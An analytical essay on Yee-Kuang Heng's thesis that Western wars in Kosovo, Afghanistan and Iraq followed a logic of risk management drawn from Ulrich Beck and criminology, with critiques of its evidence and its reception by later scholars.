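# Yee-Kuang Heng's War as Risk Management: The Risk-Society View of War and Security

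## What does it mean to call war risk management?

War as risk management explains armed conflict as a state's attempt to make a feared future harm less likely, rather than to defeat an enemy that threatens its survival. Yee-Kuang Heng (2003) set out the idea at length in *War as Risk Management* and applied it to the American and British campaigns in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. He took most of his concepts from criminology and the German sociologist Ulrich Beck.

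Heng wrote the work as a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics under Christopher Coker, a theorist of war. He is now a professor of international security, according to the University of Tokyo's *HENG, Yee Kuang* page. Heng (2002), *Unravelling the 'War' on Terrorism*, presented an early version of the argument that covered only Afghanistan. Routledge published Heng (2006), *War as risk management*, a book on the same three wars as the thesis.

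### The puzzle

By 2003 the American defence budget was larger than those of the next eight powers combined, and no state threatened the country's survival as the Soviet Union once had. The United States still kept going to war, usually alongside Britain, without any doctrine as settled as containment or deterrence had been.

The wars also ended oddly. Most Western ideas of war come from the Second World War, which had a clear aggressor, decisive battles and surrender ceremonies, and Heng argues that the recent campaigns don't fit these ideas well. Wesley Clark, the American general who commanded NATO's forces during the Kosovo campaign, said it was "not really a war". Heng admits that earlier wars didn't always fit these ideas either. The Korean War, for example, stopped with an armistice in 1953 and has technically not ended.

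Realism, the school of international relations that explains war by states' pursuit of power and survival, might have supplied an answer, but leading realists opposed some of these wars. Henry Kissinger opposed the Kosovo campaign because he saw no direct threat to American interests as traditionally conceived. Stephen Walt and John Mearsheimer criticised the war in Iraq as a distraction from the hunt for al-Qaeda. Realists broadly supported the war in Afghanistan, though Mearsheimer conceded that realism, as a theory about states, could explain little about stateless terrorists.

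Heng took the realists' opposition to the wars as a sign that realism could not fully explain them. This inference is a bit hasty, because a realist who thinks a war unwise may still be able to explain why a government chose it. Heng himself quotes the strategist Colin Gray, who held that everyone involved after September 2001 had "followed a realist script". The realists' opposition is better evidence that people who looked for a vital interest or a serious military threat in Kosovo or Iraq often failed to find one.

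Heng turned to the idea of risk because officials themselves used the term. In its 1998 Strategic Defence Review, the British Ministry of Defence wrote of moving to "stability based on active management of these risks", and listed weapons proliferation, regional instability, rogue regimes and terrorism among them. NATO adopted similar language in 1999. From Kosovo to Afghanistan, policymakers under two very different American presidents repeated that the risks of inaction outweighed the risks of action. Heng wanted a theory of why governments had come to reason like this, and he found one in sociology.

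### Beck's risk society

In *Living in the world risk society*, Beck (2006) called modern society a risk society because it is more and more occupied with "debating, preventing and managing risks that it itself has produced". Politics in such a society centres more on preventing and distributing dangers than on producing and distributing goods. Beck was most interested in manufactured risks, which come from a society's own science, industry or decisions rather than from nature or an outside enemy.

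His example is the coolant CFC. In 1974, decades after it was discovered, the chemists Rowland and Molina proposed that it was destroying the ozone layer. Nobody who put it into refrigerators could have suspected this. CFC worked exactly as intended, and only further science could reveal the harm it caused.

In *World at Risk*, Beck argues that dangers of this kind have three features. They cross borders and generations through chains of cause so long that nobody can confidently say who is responsible. Their consequences cannot be calculated. Money cannot compensate for the damage, because some of it is irreversible. Older industrial societies could live with accidents because someone could pay for them afterwards, and insurers could set premiums based on past losses. This arrangement fails when past losses are no guide and the possible loss has no limit. Beck follows the French theorist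 François Ewald in arguing that precaution then replaces compensation.

Beck's claim that dangers such as terrorism cannot be insured at all looks too strong in light of what followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, though the weaker claim that private insurers cannot cover them alone still holds. Heng points out that private insurers told Congress they could not cover a risk they could not price, and that a law of November 2002 made the federal government the insurer of last resort for terrorism. But *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism* found that the American system compensated the losses reasonably well, and that insurers and government together then rebuilt a market for terrorism cover in many contexts.

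Beck also described a change in ideals, from equality in industrial society to safety in risk society, where people want to prevent the worst more than to reach something good. Heng's example is the London Underground strikes of autumn 2002, which he says were more about safety cover than pay.

The expectation of danger matters more here than its actual level. For Beck, risk "means the anticipation of catastrophe", and people who anticipate a catastrophe feel compelled to act even if they live in the safest society in history. Politicians feel this especially strongly, since failing to act before a disaster harms them far more than overreacting. By 2006 Beck was applying the point to war. He said the invasion of Iraq was at least partly an attempt to prevent chemical or nuclear weapons from reaching terrorists, though nobody could know whether they would. He added that assuming there was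 no danger rested on the same ignorance.

### From manufactured risk to risks that others impose

Heng kept Beck's account of a society preoccupied with preventing the worst, but dropped its central concept, manufactured risk, as too narrow for his purposes. Ethnic cleansing is not a by-product of industry, and terrorism and refugee flows are only loosely connected with technology. Beck had also suggested that the person who causes a modern risk and the person who suffers it tend to become the same, as in a nuclear exchange that destroys the attacker too. Heng disagreed, arguing that societies still see danger as coming from other people, and still watch those people and take precautions against them. He therefore studied systemic risks, meaning dangers that spread through globalisation and the end of Cold War constraints, such as terrorism or the spillover of ethnic cleansing.

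Heng's adaptation makes Beck's risk-society theory usable for studying war, but also much less self-critical. Beck treated governments and scientists as possible sources of risk. Heng treats the Western state mainly as a manager of risks that others create, and he discusses its own contribution to the danger late in his account, as a side effect of its remedies.

Heng also sets aside the question of who decides what counts as a risk. Beck called the definition of risk a power game, in which Western governments and strong economic actors define risks for everyone else. Heng accepts that culture and politics shape which dangers a society chooses to notice, but he studies what policymakers do once they have decided what the risks are.

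Beck had not studied in depth how people manage risk in practice, so Heng turned to criminology, where scholars had been describing a change in how police and prisons work. *The new penology* (Slingeneyer, 2007) explains the most influential account of this change, which Malcolm Feeley and Jonathan Simon published in 1992. Under older penal policy, officials tried to find out why an offender had broken the law and to reform him. Under the "new penology", they treat crime as a normal risk, like illness or unemployment. They sort people into groups by their likelihood of offending and try to keep the total harm tolerable. Parole, once a way of bringing the offender back into the community, becomes a cheap way to monitor him.

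Heng also borrowed from situational crime prevention, which changes places to reduce opportunities for crime, for example by putting locks on windows, rather than trying to reform burglars. He proposed that Western states had begun to treat troublesome regimes and armed groups the same way, reducing their opportunities to do harm without trying very hard to reform them or bring them to justice.

Slingeneyer reports that Feeley and Simon concluded that the new penology had spread among penal professionals and academics but not among politicians, journalists or the public, who still talked about crime in moral terms. If war has changed in the same way, leaders should speak of evil while their forces do something more modest. Heng believed that this had happened, but it means he has to discount some of what leaders said while relying on other things they said.

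The idea with the most troubling implications comes from the French sociologist Robert Castel. *From dangerousness to risk* (Castel 1991) begins with nineteenth-century psychiatrists, who looked for dangerousness inside a particular patient and could prove it only after the patient had been violent. This uncertainty pushed them towards confinement, because a doctor who left a patient free took the blame if the patient attacked someone, whereas nobody could ever show that a confinement had been needless. The practice was limited because doctors had to diagnose people one at a time and asylums were expensive.

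Later administrators escaped those limits by looking for combinations of factors instead of dangerous individuals. In 1976 the French authorities began to install GAMIN, an automated system under which doctors examined every infant three times by the age of two. The doctors recorded the mother's illnesses and social facts about her, such as whether she was unmarried, a minor or a foreigner. A certain number of these factors set off an automatic alert, and a social worker or other specialist then visited the family to check whether there was any real danger. Castel called this "systematic predetection". Heng concluded from it that displaying what experts have defined as risk factors can be enough to trigger intervention, even when a person has done nothing and shown no symptoms.

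War is a big step from there. A false alert in France brought a family an unwelcome visit that could also clear them, but a bombing campaign has no such intermediate stage. Still, politicians were already borrowing terms from crime control. Heng notes that George W. Bush and his adviser Condoleezza Rice promised "zero tolerance" towards Iraq, a phrase from policing, and that in July 2002 the British defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, recommended "upstreaming" against terrorists, a term from the campaign against drugs.

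### Threat and risk

Heng's argument depends mostly on the distinction between threats and risks. In Heng's usage, a threat is a danger judged by an opponent's capabilities and intentions, while a risk is a danger judged by its probability and consequences.

An analyst of threats would have looked at the intentions and means of the hijackers of 11 September 2001. They were hostile, but they had box cutters and no army, and were negligible compared with the military power of the United States. An analyst of risks would have asked how likely such people were to succeed in a major attack and what would follow if they did. Under this approach, the possibility of mass death is reason enough to act, even though the analyst could only guess at its likelihood.

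In 1998, before the attacks, the US General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, had recommended that agencies first assess an enemy's capability and intent, then estimate the likelihood and severity of an attack. Heng thought that governments increasingly neglected the first step. He also thought that states react to threats already in view, as in the arms races of the Cold War, but try to act before a risk materializes. He associated fear with threats, which have a definite object, and anxiety with risks, which do not.

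Heng defines a risk as anything with the potential to do substantial harm, whether or not anyone can estimate its probability. The economist Frank Knight, writing in the 1920s, had reserved the word "risk" for cases in which the odds are known and used "uncertainty" for the rest. Heng found this distinction useless for security, where nobody can work out the odds of a terrorist attack. His looser definition fits how officials talk, but it makes the category very wide, and when the probability is unknown, a sufficiently terrible consequence can be the entire justification for acting.

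Other scholars doubted that the distinction between threat and risk was worth drawing. Johan Eriksson and his collaborators used the two words as synonyms, and Barry Buzan had already included probability in his account of threats. The concepts also overlap in practice, since it is hard to estimate the chance that a group will attack without some view of whether it wants to and whether it could. Heng allows for this overlap by saying that probability and consequences have come to matter in addition to capabilities and intentions. The distinction works best as a claim about which questions officials ask first and which answers they think sufficient for going to war.

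### The three stages

With these materials Heng built a list of features to look for in each war, under the headings of impetus, conduct and outcome.

The impetus for war should be a systemic risk. Heng separates this from the tactical risks of fighting, such as casualties among a state's own soldiers, which already had a large literature on "post-heroic" war. A government may find a systemic risk by scanning for future dangers, or a disaster may alert it to one. Heng borrows the term "tombstone-style" for the second case, in which the aim is to prevent another such catastrophe. He accepts that the two often mix, because officials who remember one disaster scan for signs of another like it, as they did in Kosovo after the massacre at Srebrenica.

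A war conducted as risk management has four features, and the most general is anticipation. Leaders act because of something that has not yet happened, and they justify this by what would follow if they did nothing.

The precautionary principle is the rule that lack of proof is no reason to delay action against a possible grave harm. It grew out of environmental policy, and its best-known wording is in the 1992 Rio Declaration. In practice, it shifts the burden of proof onto whoever creates the risk. Heng confines it to dangers that are both potentially catastrophic and uncertain, since a well-understood danger needs no special rule. He also notes that it can go wrong in two ways. Regulators treated asbestos as harmless until evidence of harm emerged, a false negative, while the precautions against the Y2K computer bug later proved unnecessary, a false positive. The declaration refers to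 cost-effective measures, so even in environmental policy, regulators still had to consider the cost of acting.

Surveillance provides information for both of these. By surveillance, Heng means the routine collection of information about a possible source of harm, so that a government can act early and see whether the danger is growing. Weapons inspections are his obvious international example.

Reshaping the environment through military action is like putting a lock on a window. It reduces the opportunities for harm without reforming, punishing or removing those who might cause it. The aims of the war are similarly modest. Heng expects governments to prefer safety to justice. He also expects them to prefer "nation-tending", doing just enough in a broken state to keep its dangers down, to the more ambitious nation-building.

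War as risk management succeeds when a feared harm does not occur. It has no formal surrender or clear end, because a government can reduce a risk but seldom eliminate it. The government therefore keeps monitoring the risk and acting against it, much as police do with burglary. It also has to watch for what Heng, following Beck, calls the boomerang effect, in which action against one risk creates new ones.

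The weakest part of Heng's scheme is that it judges a war by what did not happen. A harm that did not occur might not have occurred even without intervention, and Castel's example of psychiatrists shows how comfortable that ambiguity can be for the person who intervened. Heng concedes that results are hard to measure. He asks whether each war was a false positive, but he can answer this only if evidence turns up afterwards. Without such evidence, a successful war of risk management can look the same as a pointless one.

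### Method and limits

Heng asked the same questions about all three wars and chose wars that differed in ways that might disprove the pattern. They took place before and after September 2001 and under two American presidents, Bill Clinton and George W. Bush, though Tony Blair led the British government throughout. Afghanistan served as a kind of control. That war was a response to a direct attack on the United States and had broad international support, so if it also showed the features of risk management, they could not be unique to controversial wars of choice.

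Heng's evidence is public: speeches, interviews, press briefings and strategy papers, supplemented by newspapers and academic work. Secret files were still closed. He knew that officials choose their words to serve other purposes and can use talk of risk to hide their motives, so he compared what different officials said about the same problem under different administrations. This is a reasonable way to show that they shared a form of argument, but it cannot show that the argument influenced their decisions, and Heng does not say that it did. He leaves open whether governments chose risk management deliberately or stumbled into it, and he sets aside domestic politics, the media and the details of decision-making.

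Heng also does not claim that the wars were right, or even that they were the best option available. He limits his theory to Western wars between 1998 and 2003.

Managing a risk by force also has to be feasible, a condition that deserves more attention than Heng gives it. During the Cold War the danger of nuclear escalation usually ruled it out. In 2003, he writes, Iraq was manageable to an extent that North Korea was not, because North Korea had more advanced nuclear and conventional capabilities. Blair made a similar point when asked why he was not also removing Robert Mugabe or the generals who ruled Burma: he couldn't, "but when you can you should". Military capability is the measure realists use. Probability and consequences may explain why a government wants to act against a danger, but on Heng's own account military strength still decides where it can.

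## Do Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq fit the argument?

The three wars fit the argument to different degrees. Kosovo and Afghanistan show most of the features of risk management, the containment of Iraq before September 2001 shows nearly all of them, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq departs from several.

Heng starts with the similar reasons leaders gave for these wars. When Clinton began bombing Serbia in March 1999, he said that the dangers of acting were "clearly outweighed by the risks of failing to act". Blair made the same comparison when the Afghan campaign began in October 2001. Shortly before invading Iraq in March 2003, Bush said "we are now acting because the risks of inaction would be far greater". Heng repeated the claim that there was continuity from Kosovo to Iraq in a 2006 article, *The 'Transformation of War' Debate*.

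The repeated sentence is weak evidence on its own, because any leader who chooses to act has to say that acting is better than doing nothing. Heng concedes that any politician weighing options might talk this way. His case therefore depends on the other features. The thesis ends with ten findings: one about why the wars began, seven about how governments justified and fought them, and two about how they judged the results. The table lists each finding with the cases that support it most and least.

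| Finding | Clearest case | Weakest case |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risks prompted the war | Kosovo | Afghanistan, because al-Qaeda was already a threat |
| Leaders weighed action against inaction | All three wars | None |
| They acted without proof | Iraq in 2003 | Afghanistan |
| They kept the danger under surveillance | Iraq before 2003 | Iraq in 2003 |
| Force became routine | Iraq before 2003 | Iraq in 2003 |
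| They reshaped the environment | Afghanistan | Iraq in 2003 |
| They preferred nation-tending to nation-building | Afghanistan | Kosovo |
| They put prevention before justice | Kosovo | Iraq in 2003 |
| They counted non-events as success | Afghanistan | Iraq in 2003 |
| The war had no clear end and created new risks | Iraq before 2003 | None |

The 2003 invasion is the weakest case for half of the findings, although it is the clearest example of acting without proof.

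### Kosovo

Kosovo was a Serbian province with a mostly Albanian population. After Slobodan Milosevic's government revoked Kosovo's autonomy in 1989, its Albanian leaders relied on peaceful protest for years. In 1997 neighbouring Albania fell into near anarchy, and weapons looted from its arsenals reached a new guerrilla force, the Kosovo Liberation Army. Serb forces responded to the guerrillas with brutal attacks on villages. NATO began bombing on 24 March 1999, after peace talks failed, and stopped eleven weeks later, when Milosevic agreed to withdraw his forces.

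Officials worried about the fighting spreading rather than about the strength of Yugoslavia, which Serbia dominated. NATO's members had 35 times as many troops as Yugoslavia and 696 times its wealth. In 1993 Clinton's secretary of state, Warren Christopher, warned that a war in Kosovo could draw in Albania, Greece and Turkey. Blair told Parliament in March 1999 that leaving Kosovo to Serb repression would probably renew unrest in Albania and destabilise Macedonia. Clinton asked Americans to consider "the consequences of letting conflicts fester and spread" rather than how small or distant the place was. This reasoning is very close to what Heng means by judging a danger as a risk.

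Most people remember Kosovo as a humanitarian war, and Clinton gave the danger to civilians as one of his reasons for fighting it. Heng, following the scholar Adam Roberts, argues that NATO chose a poor way to protect them, since it bombed from high altitude and ruled out ground troops. This is true, but it counts against the risk-management explanation as well as the humanitarian one. Refugees were one of the main ways the conflict could destabilise neighbouring countries, so a campaign that could not stop the expulsions could not stop the spillover either.

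Before the bombing, about 260,000 people had fled their homes within Kosovo and more than 200,000 had left the province. Serb forces stepped up the ethnic cleansing once the bombing began, and NATO fed and sheltered 850,000 people for three months. Heng treats this as a boomerang effect that NATO handled fairly well, because it had already placed troops and aid nearby and the refugees eventually went home. That seems generous, since the expulsions were the harm NATO had gone to war to prevent.

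NATO also acted on uncertain evidence. American intelligence agencies were "utterly divided" over what Milosevic intended. Officials in Washington spoke of 100,000 dead, but by August 2000 the international war crimes tribunal had announced fewer than 3,000. A NATO spokesman replied that the alliance would rather be criticised for overestimating the dead than for failing to pre-empt the killing. Heng therefore calls Kosovo a false positive, but this conclusion is too hasty. The tribunal counted only recovered bodies. A lower death toll also shows only that officials exaggerated what had already happened, and is little evidence of what would have happened if NATO had stayed out. Heng agrees with the analysts Ivo Daalder and Michael O'Hanlon that things would probably have got much worse in that case.

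The war's ending fits the argument better. The State Department's spokesman said that "Milosevic is the problem", but NATO left him in power. The final agreement dropped earlier demands for a referendum on Kosovo's independence and for NATO's free movement throughout Yugoslavia. One UN official called it "the mother of all compromises". Kosovo's status remained unsettled, partly because governments feared that independence or partition would destabilise the region. Heng admits that his prediction of minimal reconstruction was wrong. He attributes the more serious effort in Kosovo to the number of countries and organisations involved.

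### Afghanistan

Heng begins the Afghan case in August 1998, when Clinton fired cruise missiles at terrorist camps in Afghanistan and a factory in Sudan after al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa. The missile strikes fit the pattern of risk management well. Thomas Pickering, a senior State Department official, said that the strike "was not retaliation; it was to prevent further attacks", and Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, said that it was "not perfect insurance". The strikes did not work, and three years later al-Qaeda carried out the September 2001 attacks.

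In October 2001 the United States and Britain attacked al-Qaeda and the Taliban, which governed most of Afghanistan and sheltered al-Qaeda. The distinction between threat and risk is hard to maintain in this case. Heng admits that al-Qaeda was an immediate threat because it had shown the intention and ability to kill on a large scale. But he argues that analysts could not count its forces as they had counted Soviet tanks, so they planned around what it might do next. Precaution mattered less than in Kosovo or Iraq because the danger had already materialised.

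Officials did talk more about preventing the next attack than about punishing the last one. Bush had wanted Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, "dead or alive". By March 2002 bin Laden had escaped, and Bush was saying that anyone who focused on one person misunderstood the mission. The country's top military officer, General Richard Myers, said that the goal "has never been to go after specific individuals". Heng takes this as a sign that disruption now came before justice, though he admits that the administration was also covering up its failure to catch bin Laden. Embarrassment explains the change at least as well, because the shift came after bin Laden escaped. American forces also kept looking for him and killed him in 2011.

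Spending on reconstruction is stronger evidence. By August 2003 the United States was spending $10 billion a year on its 9,000 troops in Afghanistan, but had spent less than $1 billion on rebuilding the country since 2001. The defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said the main goal was to keep Afghanistan from becoming a training ground for terrorists again. But overthrowing the Taliban removed a government, which went well beyond reshaping the environment. Heng passes over this rather easily by treating the Taliban's defeat as the loss of a terrorist sanctuary.

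In his 2002 article, Heng argued that the word "war" had misled people into expecting a decisive result, whereas the "war" on terrorism was more like the "wars" on drugs and crime. Success would consist mostly of non-events. Rumsfeld's deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, said much the same in July 2002: "victory is going to be measured by what does not happen".

This standard is very easy to meet. When a reporter suggested in September 2002 that the campaign was going badly, Rumsfeld answered that troops were finding few Taliban fighters because they had succeeded in dispersing them. If the troops had found many, he could have used that as a reason to continue the campaign. Dispersal also created a problem that Heng counts as a boomerang effect, because surviving members of al-Qaeda moved to places such as Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan's tribal areas, where they were harder to watch. In October 2002, CIA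 director George Tenet told Congress that the group had reconstituted itself.

### Containing Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It kept economic sanctions in place and sent inspectors to check. The United States, Britain and France also set up no-fly zones over northern and southern Iraq, meant to protect Kurds and Shiites from Saddam Hussein's air force. In December 1998, after Iraq had repeatedly obstructed the inspectors, American and British aircraft bombed suspected weapons sites for 70 hours in Operation Desert Fox.

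Heng calls the Iraq policy of these years almost textbook risk management. Albright described Iraq as "a threat of the future rather than a present threat". Officials promised only to "degrade" its weapons programmes, and the defence secretary, William Cohen, said they were not trying to destabilise the regime. Blair said he would strike again if surveillance showed that Iraq was rebuilding.

The use of force also became routine. Aircraft flew more than 5,000 combat sorties over northern Iraq alone between December 1998 and August 1999. Iraqi gunners fired at the patrols, the patrols bombed Iraqi air defences, and newspapers hardly reported it. In February 2001 Bush himself called the bombing "routine". Critics complained that it had no end in sight and that Saddam was still in power. Heng answers that they applied the wrong test, because the policy aimed only to keep Saddam from attacking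 his neighbours or rebuilding his weapons.

The policy was less tidy than this suggests. In 1998 the Iraq Liberation Act made removing Saddam an official American aim, and Clinton had already said that sanctions would remain while Saddam was in power. Desert Fox ended the inspections, and Iraq did not readmit inspectors for four years. Heng calls surveillance the vehicle of risk management, so it is odd that his nearly textbook case includes an operation that left intelligence agencies relying on satellites and fragmentary reports. He acknowledges this damage to surveillance as another boomerang effect. Counting non-events also leaves out the great harm that sanctions did to Iraqi civilians.

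### The invasion of 2003

After the attacks of September 2001, Washington would accept less risk from Iraq, although officials had learned little new about Iraq itself. Rumsfeld said that what had changed was "our appreciation of vulnerability". He and others now feared that Saddam would give weapons to terrorists. Blair told Parliament in March 2003 that the association between terrorists and states seeking such weapons was "loose", but that the possibility of the two coming together was "a real and present danger".

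Heng sees Iraq as the clearest use of the precautionary principle in the three wars, and the evidence supports him. In June 2002 Rumsfeld told NATO ministers that "absolute proof cannot be a precondition for action". That September the American Defense Intelligence Agency reported that Iraq probably had chemical munitions, while acknowledging that it had no direct information. Bush called his doctrine pre-emption, but the Pentagon's dictionary defines pre-emption as an attack based on incontrovertible evidence that the enemy is about to strike, so Heng is right to call the invasion preventive.

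The Iraq war fits the rest of the scheme badly. Rumsfeld also described the danger to Congress as a threat rather than a risk, citing Iraq's "intentions and capabilities". Inspectors had returned in November 2002, and the invasion ended their work. American forces tried twice to kill Saddam and then offered a reward for his capture. Heng concludes that an attempt to manage a risk had turned into an attempt to eliminate a threat. He would have preferred more inspections, continued patrols and occasional strikes. France and Germany had suggested extending the no-fly zones to the whole country. After the invasion, looters reached the nuclear site at Tuwaitha, which raised the chance that dangerous material would leak out.

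Heng attributes the invasion to impatience and says that it does not invalidate his model. This is only partly convincing. The invasion is a counterexample if the model predicts that governments will manage dangers patiently and settle for partial results. If the model is meant to show only that they would have done better to be patient, it is advice rather than an explanation of what they did.

The invasion may also have followed from thinking in terms of risk. Containment always leaves some chance of disaster, so it will never satisfy leaders who won't accept even a small chance and don't think they need proof before acting. Precaution and modest aims are both part of Heng's account of risk management, but over Iraq precaution favoured invasion while modest aims favoured containment. He comes close to saying this when he writes that the escalation revealed flaws in risk management.

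### The missing weapons

When Heng finished his thesis in August 2003, search teams had found no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons in Iraq. He concluded from this that precaution had gone wrong, because the danger was less urgent than officials had said. He also concluded that the earlier policy had apparently worked, since sanctions, inspections and bombing had kept Saddam from rebuilding his arsenal.

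The conclusions that precaution misfired and that containment worked are compatible. If containment had kept Iraq disarmed, there was no need to invade in order to disarm it. The absence of weapons is almost enough to show that precaution misfired, but to show that containment worked, one also has to show why the weapons were absent. Saddam might have given them up because of sanctions or air strikes, or for reasons of his own.

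The absence of an attack is weak evidence that a war reduced the danger. Suppose the chance of a major terrorist attack is 10 per cent a year without a war and 5 per cent with one. A year without an attack is then very likely either way, at 90 or 95 per cent. Someone who first thought it equally likely that the war had halved the danger or done nothing should raise the probability that it helped from 50 to about 51 per cent after one year without an attack, and to only about 63 per cent after ten such years in a row. The evidence is even weaker for rarer harms, which include the catastrophes that most worry governments.

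Better evidence has to come from the people who might have done the harm. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, had access to captured officials and documents. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons. It attributed this to Saddam's wish to escape sanctions, or to his fear of attack if anyone discovered them. It judged that he had hoped to rebuild once sanctions were gone.

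These findings support Heng's view of containment much better than the failed search alone does, but they support some parts of it more than others. Desert Fox cannot have caused Iraq to destroy weapons seven years earlier, although it may have added to Saddam's fear of what would happen if he made more. The case for sanctions is stronger. The findings also make it more likely that the invasion was a false positive, at least as a response to existing weapons. Someone who expected sanctions to collapse could still argue that Saddam's hopes of rebuilding meant the danger had only been postponed.

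Heng was more careful than his talk of vindication suggests. He wrote that more convincing evidence of weapons might still appear. He also recorded a claim by Saddam's aides that Saddam had destroyed the weapons but kept other countries guessing to deter an invasion. On Afghanistan, he noted that a lull in attacks might mean only that terrorists needed more time to prepare.

Heng's best defence is that the governments themselves measured success by non-events. Wolfowitz's and Rumsfeld's remarks support him, and a scholar can describe how officials judged a war without agreeing with them. But Heng goes further when he writes that the missing weapons vindicated containment. That is a claim about what Saddam would have done without containment, and nobody had enough evidence to make it in 2003.

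## How was the argument received, and does it stand up?

Heng's argument stands up fairly well as an account of how governments justify and limit their wars, but less well as an explanation of why they start them. Other scholars treated it as part of a wider debate about risk and security, and argued more about what "risk" means than about Kosovo, Afghanistan or Iraq.

In *Risk analysis* (2012), Karen Lund Petersen surveyed this debate and found that scholars of risk and scholars of security had hardly spoken to one another until recently. Sociologists, economists and natural scientists studied risk, while International Relations scholars studied security, until terrorism and climate change gave them a common subject.

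*National security risks?*, a study of British strategy documents from 1998 to 2011, uses Petersen's work to sort the debate into three schools. Political risk analysts estimate how likely a war or an expropriation is and how much damage it would do, much as an insurer would. Beck's followers describe a change in society as a whole, and many of them hope that shared dangers will lead states to cooperate. Followers of the French philosopher Michel Foucault study how governments use risk to monitor and control people. Heng belongs mostly with Beck's followers, though he wrote about force rather than cooperation, which they tended to write about.

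Petersen complained that security scholars relied on general phrases such as "risk society", which can hide how differently officials use the idea in their daily work. The criticism applies to Heng too, because he studied what leaders said in public rather than how their staff assessed risks.

Williams (2008) made a case close to Heng's in *(In)Security Studies, Reflexive Modernization and the Risk Society*. He argued that Western policymakers now had to manage diverse, shapeless risks instead of fixed, measurable threats, and that scholars should rethink the use of force and international law accordingly. *Winging it?*, a study of British defence procurement, starts from Heng's book but makes a more critical argument, that risk management turned military personnel into workers and "economic citizens", with grave human consequences.

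### Rasmussen, Griner and Coker

The Danish scholar Mikkel Vedby Rasmussen had applied Beck's ideas to NATO before Heng finished his thesis. In a 2001 article, he argued that the alliance was redefining security in terms of risk, and that managing change in Europe had replaced clear goals as its measure of success. He developed this into a theory of strategy in *The risk society at war* (2006), arguing that matching means to ends, which used to guide Western strategy, no longer suits the dangers of the twenty-first century.

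Gilles Van Nederveen's review of Rasmussen's *The Risk Society at War* shows how Rasmussen differed from Heng. Rasmussen thought Western governments had turned war into a bureaucratic calculation of risks while their enemies saw it as an opportunity, and that the West had to break this habit. Heng saw the same habit but was more comfortable with it, and he criticised the invasion of Iraq as a departure from it.

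Heng also thought Rasmussen had explained how governments spot risks, but not how they manage them. Rasmussen was a constructivist, meaning he studied how ideas and language shape what people regard as a danger. Heng accepted part of this view and called his own position "realist constructivist".

Shlomo Griner published a reply to Rasmussen in 2002. Heng cited it when warning against confusing risks with threats, but dismissed it in a footnote as "rather unsatisfactory" without saying why. He was more specific about Rasmussen, who he thought relied too heavily on Beck and too little on other research about risk. Heng defined risk more broadly, by probability and consequences. This gives researchers something to look for in a speech or strategy paper, but it doesn't show who decided that a danger mattered.

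Christopher Coker, Heng's former supervisor, made the broader claim in *War in an Age of Risk* (2009) that war itself had evolved into an exercise in risk management. Reviewing the book in 2010, Claudia Aradau listed anxiety and complexity among its main contributions.

Heng had mentioned anxiety, but Coker made it the dominant feature of a risk society. In *War & The Risk Society* (2017), Coker gave the example of two snipers who killed ten people around Washington in 2002. Some residents wore bullet-proof vests to mow their lawns, and school districts kept a million children indoors at lunch, although the danger to any one person was tiny. Coker thought armies had become anxious in the same way. Members of the coalition in Afghanistan placed more than 110 restrictions on what their troops could do. He called the drone "the ultimate risk management weapon" because it lets a society fight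 without committing itself.

These examples conflate two things that Heng kept separate. A drone protects its operators, which is a tactical matter, but it may or may not reduce the danger of terrorism at home.

Complexity is a more serious challenge to Heng. Coker argued that nobody can foresee all the effects of a war, because the societies it disrupts react in unpredictable ways. He traced Islamic State, for example, to prisoners whom American forces took during their troop surge in Iraq. Aradau wanted more detail on how such complex systems work, and she objected to Coker discussing disease, climate change and slums as if they were areas of warfare. But his basic point is hard to dismiss. Heng treated boomerang effects as something careful governments should watch for. If these effects are a normal result of war, a government can seldom know in advance whether fighting will reduce the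 total danger.

### Reasons and justifications

Heng accepted that politicians could use the language of risk as a "fig leaf" for a war they wanted for other reasons, but he set hidden motives aside as too hard to verify. He added that managing risk could be one reason among several. These limits are sensible, but he applied them unevenly. He dismissed talk of human rights in Afghanistan and Iraq as an afterthought, yet took talk of risk as a guide to what governments were doing.

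*National security risks?* is a useful check on the argument because it tracks the languages of risk and threat through more than a decade of British documents. It classifies words such as uncertainty, prevention and resilience as the language of risk, and words such as enemy, urgency and defence as the language of threat. Officials used the language of risk mostly for uncertain future dangers, distant conflicts, budget cuts and disaster preparation.

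British officials came to describe terrorism as a threat rather than a risk. In 1998 the Ministry of Defence listed terrorism as one risk among many. In 2002 it wrote of enemies and of eliminating terrorism. By 2010 terrorism appeared under the heading "Tier One risks", but the text below still described it as a threat. Officials also described distant conflicts as threats when they discussed direct harm to Britain, for example from terrorists sheltering in failed states.

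This is awkward for Heng. As he would expect, the language of risk was common for the kind of danger behind a war like Kosovo, but it was much less common for the danger that was the main reason British troops went to Afghanistan. The study does not refute him, because it covers strategy documents rather than the speeches leaders made when they went to war. But it suggests that officials turned to the language of threat when they most needed to persuade people.

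Heng could reply that practice matters more than vocabulary. According to the study itself, Britain's detention of suspects without trial and its heavier surveillance followed the precautionary principle, even though officials justified them as answers to an urgent threat. Feeley and Simon had noticed a similar gap between how professionals managed crime and how politicians talked about it. But this reply would considerably weaken Heng's own case, because it separates what governments do from what they say, and much of his evidence is what they said.

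A British parliamentary committee gave further reason for doubt in 2012, when it looked for evidence that the 2010 National Security Strategy had influenced later decisions, including the response to the Arab Spring, and found none. The strategy ranked dangers by likelihood and impact, and *National security risks?* concludes that a main purpose of the ranking was to make defence cuts look scientific.

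The reasons leaders give in public can still shape a war even if they did not cause it. A leader who promises to reduce a danger can stop fighting once the danger seems low enough, but one who promises to remove a tyrant will find it harder to leave him in office. The language of risk would therefore better explain how NATO could settle with Milosevic than why it began bombing.

### A very broad concept

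Heng's concept of risk may be broad enough to fit almost any war. He noted that people use the word for the probability of an event, for its consequences, or for any dangerous situation, as when officials said that Saddam "posed risks". He thought insisting on one sense would not help, and pointed out that scholars of international relations had always worked with ideas such as power and the national interest without agreeing on what they meant. The comparison is not very reassuring, since critics of realism have long complained that realists can use power and interest to explain any war after the event.

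Fighting to prevent a future danger is also very old. Thucydides traced the Peloponnesian War to Sparta's fear of the growing power of Athens. Heng's definitions can account for this case because Sparta feared a rival's strength, which makes Athens a threat in his terms.

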